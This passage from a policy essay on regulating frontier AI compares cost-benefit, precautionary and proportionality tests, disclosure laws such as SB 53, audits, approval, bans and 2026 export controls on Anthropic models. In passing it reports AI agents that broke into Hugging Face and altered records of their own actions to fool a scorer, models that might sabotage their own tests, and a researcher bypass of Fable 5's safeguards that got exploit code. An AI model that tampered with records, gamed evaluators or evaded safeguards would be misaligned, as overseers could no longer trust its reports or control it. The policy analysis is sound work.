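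The standard allows some risk, because no useful model is free of it. A model would fail the standard if it did more harm than good even with every sensible safeguard. But the standard applies to the model as a whole and does not test whether one more safeguard is worth its cost.

Suppose a model has $100 billion of benefits and an expected loss from catastrophes of $20 billion, so it easily meets the standard. A further safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the expected loss would save $10 billion, leaving society $9 billion better off. An IVO could suggest this safeguard, but could not truthfully call it necessary, because the developer already meets the standard without it.

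British workplace safety law deals with this better by requiring employers to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. Since the 1949 mining case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A developer under that duty would have to adopt the $1 billion safeguard. Congress could keep the bill's standard as an upper limit on risk and add a similar duty.

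The bill also permits very large risks when a model's benefits are large. A model with $100 billion of benefits would pass even with a 9 per cent chance of causing a disaster that killed 100,000 people, because the expected loss would be $90 billion. The most capable models will probably have both the largest benefits and the greatest power to do harm, so the standard would be loosest for the most dangerous models.

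The comparison also counts all of a model's anticipated benefits but only its catastrophic harms, so widespread small frauds would not weigh against it. The bill does not specify what to compare the model with, although the model's real benefit is only its improvement on the models people already have. The developer will usually have the best data on benefits, and an optimistic forecast would allow it to take more risk.

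### The precautionary principle and maximin

Some people think it is a mistake to calculate expected losses when nobody knows the probability. Under the precautionary principle, serious possible harm can justify protective action before it is scientifically certain. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version does not settle how much to spend, and judging whether a measure is "cost-effective" still requires comparing its cost with the harm it might prevent, which the principle seemed to avoid.

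Stronger versions of the precautionary principle make the developer prove that a product is safe before anyone can use it. For frontier AI this would amount to a ban, because no test can show that a general-purpose model will never cause a catastrophe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions forbid every option, including regulation, because rules also create risks. For example, withholding a model that could help someone start an epidemic may also delay a vaccine.

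Maximin, the worst-case form of precaution, means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of probability. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who lived by it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

Maximin is also a poor justification for ordinary safeguards. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with nerve agents still leaves mass poisoning possible, so the worst outcome is the same with or without it. Only a measure that makes the disaster impossible improves the worst case. Even a complete ban might not do that, because a hostile government might then build the technology alone, which some people consider the worst outcome of all.

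The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for a narrower set of cases. Drawing on John Rawls, he argues that it is reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, the cautious option gives people nearly everything they care about, and the alternatives could end in something unacceptable. He also requires the danger to be realistic. Restricting frontier AI as a whole does not clearly meet these conditions, because it could mean giving up cures for major diseases. Withholding the weights of a model that could design a pandemic virus might meet them. Researchers could still get most of the benefit through supervised access, and nobody could recall the weights if publishing them proved to be a mistake.

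### Proportionality in EU law

EU courts judge measures by the principle of proportionality, which does not require governments to express every effect in money. A measure must be suitable for its aim and the least burdensome of the suitable options, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The Court of Justice applied this test in the *Fedesa* case of 1990, when it upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. It also held that judges should overturn such a policy only if it is manifestly inappropriate, which leaves legislators a great deal of freedom.

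In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the EU's lower court relied on precaution to uphold a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists disagreed about whether the drug endangered people. But it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough to justify a ban, and that the authorities needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to both precaution and proportionality.

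A regulator can often identify the less burdensome option without knowing the probability of a disaster. If checking customers' identities would prevent as much misuse as withdrawing a model, the government should choose the checks, whether the danger is large or small. The last part of the proportionality test is much vaguer. It provides no common scale, so two officials who agree on every fact may disagree about whether a burden is out of proportion. The test also mainly protects companies from excessive rules, so a government that demands too little of them will rarely fail it.

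### Waiting in order to learn

If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, it may be worth slowing its use until people find out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model this choice mathematically in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity growth, but people may misuse it, and society learns about the danger over time. Industries can adopt the technology at different times. The damage is partly irreversible because some industries cannot easily return to the old technology once the harm appears.

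Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. The economists also found that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, the technology should be adopted more slowly when its productivity grows faster. A more powerful technology offers larger benefits, but it also puts more at risk before anyone has learned whether it is safe. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for all industries helps but is generally not enough, because the best pace differs between industries.

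The result depends on the model's assumption that knowledge comes with time. If people instead discover harms mainly by using a technology, they learn little by waiting, and earlier adoption may be better as long as they can reverse it. People learned how OpenAI's agents would behave in July 2026 only by running them. A limited release to testers fits both arguments fairly well for a closed model, which the developer can withdraw, but badly for an open-weight model, whose release is permanent.

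"Wait and see" can also mean delaying the rule instead of the technology, as Sunak proposed in 2023. Delaying the rule makes sense when better evidence is coming soon, the harm in the meantime is reversible, and the government has decided in advance which test results it would act on.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have also studied how much danger a society should accept in return for the wealth that advanced AI might create. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration.

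In this model, people should keep using the AI until v = g/δ, where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. With the figures above, g/δ is 10. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six years' consumption, so the growth is at first worth the risk. As people get richer, v rises because their lives are better and they need extra money less, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

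How long people should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing (logarithmic utility), they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, so that wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and have faced a total risk of 4 per cent. This second result uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common assumption in economics. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk (g/δ) is only 5, and they should not start at all under either assumption.

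Jones then considers a case in which adopting AI brings a one-time risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. Even infinite wealth raises this limit only to 7.1 per cent, because money can add only so much to wellbeing. Longer lives raise it much more. If AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, the limit for 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent.

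Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. In their main case, society may do better not to develop AI that could replace all human labour if some risk of extinction would remain. That conclusion can change only if wellbeing has no upper limit. Because so much depends on an assumption about wellbeing, none of Jones's limits should be written into a regulation. Jones also leaves out two options that regulators have, spending money to make AI safer and waiting until it is. A government may also be choosing between audits and licences rather than deciding whether to have AI at all.

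Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than a year's output per person. In the main case, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction over a decade. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if people care nothing for future generations.

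Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different assumptions, and the optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the runs, however, it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The unknown r in the worked example presents the same difficulty. The model strongly supports research into which safeguards work, but gives much weaker support to any particular rule. Even 1 per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than a thousand times the cost of the rule in the example, and nobody has shown how to spend that much usefully on AI safety.

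*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the argument that faster technological progress can shorten the dangerous period by bringing safety sooner. This is convincing only if the methods for controlling AI improve at least as fast as AI itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that they may not.

### Extreme losses and tiny probabilities

All these calculations become unstable when the possible loss has no clear limit, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in a 2009 paper on climate change. When people have little experience of extreme events, they have to allow for errors in their own estimates, so the probability they assign falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. If the losses grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the expected loss has no upper limit.

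Suppose, using invented figures, that a $1 trillion disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and that a disaster ten times as large is always one-fifth as likely. The $1 trillion disaster adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, the $10 trillion disaster adds $2 billion and the $100 trillion disaster adds $4 billion. The total grows as long as the analyst keeps adding larger disasters. Weitzman concluded that a precise cost-benefit figure can be misleading, because the result may depend mostly on the largest disaster the analyst included. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

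Tiny probabilities can still dominate the comparison even if regulators set a maximum loss. If the maximum is the value of every American life, the $200 million rule in the worked example breaks even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 3.4 million. Almost any frightening story could justify such a rule. Someone could also use the same reasoning to demand the opposite rule, arguing that slowing AI at all is unacceptable because humanity might need a superintelligent system to deflect an asteroid. William Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions about the tail of the probability distribution and people's aversion to loss.

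Weitzman replied that there are only a few serious candidates for a global catastrophe and that each deserves its own rough estimate. Supporters of AI regulation can add that their case does not depend on tiny probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million, and even the sceptics' median for AI is more than a thousand times higher. This comparison is a good answer to the charge that AI risk is only one strange story among many, but it is weaker than it looks because scientists can estimate the asteroid risk from craters and orbits, while the AI figure is a matter of opinion.

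A regulator can limit the problem by doing the calculation twice, once with disasters of up to perhaps 100,000 deaths and once with extinction included. If the rule's benefits exceed its costs in the first calculation, the dispute about extreme losses hardly matters. If they do so only in the second, the regulator should ask for much better evidence that the rule works, because a rule that might push development into a less careful country could increase the risk of extinction, and even a small increase would mean a very large expected loss.

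## Choosing between disclosure, audits, approval and bans

After comparing the danger with the cost, a regulator has to choose a rule. Stricter rules give the government more control over which models reach the public but usually cost developers more. The rules also differ in who decides whether a model is safe enough.

| Option | Example | Who decides whether a model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
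| Voluntary testing | Britain's AI Security Institute | The developer |
| Published safety framework | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, which must follow its own plan |
| Required assessment and mitigation | EU code of practice | The developer, supervised by a regulator that can fine it |
| Independent assessment | FRONTIER Act | A licensed private body, for the largest developers |
| Approval before release | Proposals in Britain and the United States | A government agency |
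| Prohibition | Sanders and Casar's proposed ban | The legislature |

### Voluntary testing

In voluntary testing, a developer gives a government institute access to a model, usually before release. The institute's staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and the developer can fix what they find. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for both misuse and loss of control. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. Testing takes some staff time and perhaps a few days, and developers get expert help in return.

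Cooperation also allows tests that an ordinary customer could not run. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, on a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted weakness. Both models found a way through the network.

But AISI cannot make anyone take part. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic did not explain why. Later that month the White House reportedly asked leading American developers to withhold new models from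 AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days.

The decision on Mythos 5.1 probably did little immediate harm, because Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners and AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it exposed the main weakness of voluntary testing, which is that developers have the most reason to refuse when they are in a hurry or expect a bad result. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said an institute in this position "has no teeth" and called for compulsory testing.

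Secrecy about testing makes it hard to notice when a company refuses to take part. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked which companies had given AISI early access, a minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. The American scheme is no more open. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models the June 2026 order covers, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its testing framework.

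In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

### Published safety frameworks

SB 53 turns some promises that developers had already made into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if the model could, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year.

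A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results each time it releases a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only a basic report. All frontier developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Staff who work on safety cannot be fired for reporting dangers to the Attorney General.

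These duties cover both terrorist misuse and loss of control, but the law does not require any particular safeguard or let an official block a release. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline and added a yearly independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and identifies any material departures.

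### What California cut from SB 53

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. Senator Wiener left the ban and the shutdown requirement out of SB 53, his later bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists further cuts that addressed opponents' concerns.

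An earlier version of SB 53 required large developers to have yearly audits, starting in 2030, of whether they followed their own safety protocols. Removing this requirement saved developers a fee that would have been small for companies of their size, and spared them from opening their records to outsiders. But it also removed California's only routine way to check whether companies follow their protocols. The Attorney General now has to rely on whistleblowers, incidents and contradictions in what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

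Legislators raised the revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million, which helped medium-sized companies most. Based on the highest rough estimate for New York's similar bill, the duties would have cost a firm about $840,000 in the first year, or nearly 1 per cent of revenue for a firm with $100 million. The drawback is that the public learns very little about the models of firms below the new threshold. Their basic report must give a model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use, but not the results of any safety test, such as whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

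The maximum penalty in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower maximum protects companies from a ruinous fine for a paperwork mistake, which business groups had feared. It also does little to deter the largest developers, since a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour. SB 1047 would have let the state claim up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence. The state could have kept fines low for late documents and high for ignoring a safety framework, and the earlier version of SB 53 did have tiered penalties.

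Developers no longer have to publish their risk assessments for models that only their own staff use. Instead, they send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The office keeps the summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help thieves or rivals. But a loss of control may well begin with a model in internal use, and outside researchers can no longer check the company's reasoning. Protection now depends on whether the office has staff who can judge the quality of the summaries.

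Legislators also narrowed which incidents developers must report. A loss of control now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under a separate provision on models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, since some of the agents altered records of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company. California might therefore receive no report of the kind of near miss that regulators learn most from. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists loss of control as an incident without requiring an injury, so that act would avoid this problem.

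Another cut removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee's analysis points out that this excludes auditors and the outside specialists whom companies hire to attack their models. These people are among the most likely to discover a danger, and their contracts are easy to end.

### Should a legislature start with disclosure?

The main argument for disclosure is that legislators do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way out of this "evidence dilemma". Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them choose their safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence, which officials can then use to write better rules. Companies can also replace an obsolete safety test without waiting for the legislature to amend a statute.

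Disclosure also makes it harder for companies to hide what they know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, pointed to the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking caused cancer, as a warning. Under SB 53, a developer would break the law if it found that its model could help make a weapon and publicly denied it. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it relied on disclosure rather than what the company called "prescriptive technical mandates". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reported that OpenAI and Google did not oppose the law but wanted a national standard.

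The case against disclosure is that a company can publish a weak plan and follow it perfectly. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set the thresholds itself. A company could choose a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, then truthfully report that none had. The law also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that makes precise promises takes a greater legal risk than one that writes "we take appropriate measures". A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

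Disclosure puts some pressure on companies, because critics can object to a vague framework and customers can choose a more careful supplier. But this pressure is unreliable. Few people read the frameworks, and a company may worry more about a faster rival than about criticism. The report behind SB 53 concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification.

Disclosure is still a sensible first step because it places so little burden on companies, but legislators could have made it harder to evade while keeping that burden low. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for every framework within 180 days. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a panel advising Newsom recommended that the state,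 rather than the companies, set baseline standards. The panel met after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, so these incidents seem to have done more than company filings to change the governor's approach.

### Required assessment and mitigation

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must identify the risks, test the model, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept, with a margin for error. They promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

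The company must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. In most cases it must use independent evaluators as well as its own staff, with exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company cannot find anyone qualified. It must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

This approach suits both risks because it requires developers to test whether their safeguards withstand an attacker, which addresses misuse, and imposes duties during development, which addresses loss of control. Compliance costs more than disclosure because a company may have to delay a model or add safeguards, but The Future Society's estimates suggest that the testing and paperwork are a tiny part of the cost of a large model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused, arguing that the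 code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The AI Act allows much larger fines than California does. The maximum for these developers is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million.

The weak point is the word "acceptable", because a developer sets its own limit and then judges whether its model is within it. An optimistic company may accept a danger that other people would not. The AI Office can challenge this judgement, but only if its staff know enough to argue with the people who built the model. The public may not know enough to help them, because much of the European documentation goes privately to the regulator, whereas California requires developers to publish their frameworks.

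### Independent assessment

An outside assessor can check whether a developer follows its safety plan or whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require the first, simpler check every year for large developers and both checks for very large ones. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the difference to marking an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging whether the argument is sound takes much longer.

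LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that compliance audits make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and give outsiders findings they can trust more than a company's own. Companies may also feel less pressure to rush if they can see that their rivals are keeping their promises. But a compliance audit doesn't strengthen a weak framework. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* compares such an audit to a detective who checks only that an alibi is consistent. It calls for assessors to repeat a developer's capability tests and attack the developer's safeguards.

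The FRONTIER Act's IVOs would come closer to this, because they would judge whether a very large developer's framework, management and safeguards were adequate. They would have access to the developer's unredacted records at any time. An IVO would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the penalty for a month-long violation could be about 30 times California's maximum.

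IVOs could address both risks, and they could examine models in internal use, which a test just before release cannot do. King favours them because Congress would not have to write today's technical standards into a statute, and private firms could attract specialists the government cannot. The idea goes back to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet goals set by the government. Hadfield later advised Newsom on his November recommendations.

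Besides paying the fee, developers have to give assessors some of their senior engineers' time, and every outsider with access to a model might leak its secrets. An independent verification organization (IVO) might also approve whatever a developer does, which is more likely because the developer pays it.

### Paying and finding the auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose and pay its own IVO. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) compares this to the way banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an American company that tests products against independent standards and has long experience of how products fail.

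King expects competition to improve the assessors' work, because no developer would want an IVO known to be slow or incompetent. That is plausible for speed and price, but a developer may also avoid an IVO known to be strict. There would be only a handful of clients, so losing one might halve an IVO's income. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

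The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a lax IVO. This threat works only if officials can recognise a bad assessment before a disaster reveals it, so the government would need its own expertise. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs are.

Newsom's advisers suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to companies, which is a better remedy. The developer would still pay the auditor but could not reward leniency with more work. However, an official might choose a poor auditor or one who does not understand the company's systems. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting the company reject one candidate from a list.

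It is unclear whether there are enough good auditors. The first version of SB 53 to require audits delayed them to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of private information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would withstand an attempt to deceive the auditor.

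Britain's AI assurance industry provides 12,500 jobs, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but few of those workers could judge whether a frontier model might sabotage its own tests. Brookings estimated that SB 53's fuller duties covered only five to eight companies, so a few teams of perhaps 20 or 30 specialists might be enough to audit them all. But the same companies also want to hire these specialists, often for much more money. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works for Anthropic.

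Auditors' access matters as much as how many of them there are. Lorica notes that Anthropic has begun giving METR researchers access like an employee's. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive). Legislators could sensibly require compliance audits now and phase in the harder assessments as the regulator licenses enough competent teams.

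### Approval before release

Under an approval rule, a developer needs an agency's permission to proceed. This protects strongly against misuse, because the agency can demand better safeguards before any customer gets the model. Like any check at release, it protects much less against loss of control. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that restrictions immediately before release do not slow the development of more capable models.

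Dario Amodei of Anthropic tried to address both points in a proposal on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests, backed by government power to block unsafe models. He also suggested a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. In Britain, the Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and delay or prohibit releases, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

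Delay is the largest drawback, and Amodei's waiting period would come at the stage where delay is most disruptive, because each model would hold up the next. For someone worried about loss of control, that slowdown is the purpose of the rule. Rich developers could also bear the wait more easily than newcomers, so Ferguson's warning about "moat digging" has some merit.

An approval system also needs enough testers. If eight companies each released a new or substantially changed model every two months, an agency would have to examine 48 a year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the American testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Even if the centre did nothing else, it could spend only around $200,000 on each model. An agency this small would have to delay safe models or approve some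 that it had barely examined.

Legislators may try to prevent long delays by setting a deadline for testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposal for a compulsory government test that could not block a release and that developers could ignore once the deadline passed. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency could not protect the public well. If a deadline is necessary, the agency should at least be able to extend it when a test finds something alarming.

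The United States has tried a form of approval without passing a law for it. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models and then let them return, and OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials showed they could act quickly, but companies had no assurance that the government would treat rivals alike. A statute with clear criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer to developers, even if it were stricter.

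Such a law would be hard to pass. Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. With 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protections are more likely to win such majorities.

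Requiring approval is easiest to justify for steps that nobody can reverse. An agency with few staff could therefore concentrate on open-weight releases of the most capable models and on decisions to let a model do much of the work of building its successor. For closed models, monitoring after release may adequately replace a long review.

### Prohibition

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban "artificial superintelligence". According to WLRN, their summary defined it as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or are capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. Casar argues that no test or waiting period is adequate for a system that people cannot control.

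If that premise is correct, only a ban removes the danger. Audits and approvals depend on someone noticing a problem in time, and AISI has warned that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A ban also makes sense to people who think the risk of extinction outweighs faster growth, as it can in Jones's calculations.

A ban on superintelligence would do little about terrorist misuse, because an attacker can get help from far less capable models. It could also prevent enormous benefits if superintelligent systems would have cured diseases or made everyone much richer. Amodei opposes a ban because of these lost benefits and because he fears that authoritarian governments would build the technology first.

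The ban's definition would cause trouble before any of these arguments were settled. Today's models already outperform most people at many intellectual tasks and fail at others that a child can do. If "match or exceed" means on some tasks, the ban would cover products that millions of people use, but if it means on every task, the ban would miss a very dangerous system that failed at just one. The clause about dominating humans is closer to the real fear, but no laboratory can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so officials would have to set a measurable limit well below that point.

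Other proposals target recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. Newsom's advisers recommended giving California the power to cap it. Lorica asks whether such a rule would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve training software, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result. A broad rule would forbid much of the work that leading laboratories already do.

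A narrower prohibition would be easier to enforce. A government could forbid companies to let a model start a large training run, change its own safeguards or copy its weights to another computer without a named person's approval. An inspector could check the records of these actions, and a developer would know in advance whether it was about to break the law.

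## Giving government the power to stop a model

Audits and release tests follow a timetable, but someone may discover a danger the day after a model passes. An emergency power lets a government restrict or shut down a model at short notice. Two bills in Congress and a draft by Anthropic would each create such a power. The three proposals differ on what has to go wrong first, who decides, and when a court can step in. In June 2026, the US government stopped two models without any law written for the purpose, which makes those events a useful test for all three.

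### The June 2026 order and the ban on Anthropic's models

President Trump signed his executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

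The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The framework therefore offers little protection against biological weapons or loss of control. The order also says that nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend software. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June to say that both models were subject to export controls. The controls barred access for anyone abroad and for any foreign national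 in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone that evening.

The government cited national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The directive reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a way past the safeguards, which made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026).

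Anthropic gives its side in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no extra help.

Anthropic had a lot at stake in this dispute, and its tests do not fully answer the government's worry. Someone who gets past a filter for a minor task may later do so for a serious one, and Anthropic itself described the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws. But a bypass alone cannot be enough reason to withdraw a model. The Government Accountability Office's investigators got past the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested, so a regulator who applied that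 standard evenly would have to withdraw them all.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company had also promised officials earlier access to new models, staff to work with their testers, and computing power for government research.

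OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had not originally planned to limit the release, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and did not think the process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

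The direct effects were the loss of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks and a 12-day delay to GPT-5.6. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, though they could still use its older models. Even with the ban over, the new filter stops more harmless requests during routine coding. The ban also affected security work, because it kept the newest version of Mythos from firms in Anthropic's programme for defenders. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). RANE warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

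### Licensing without a statute

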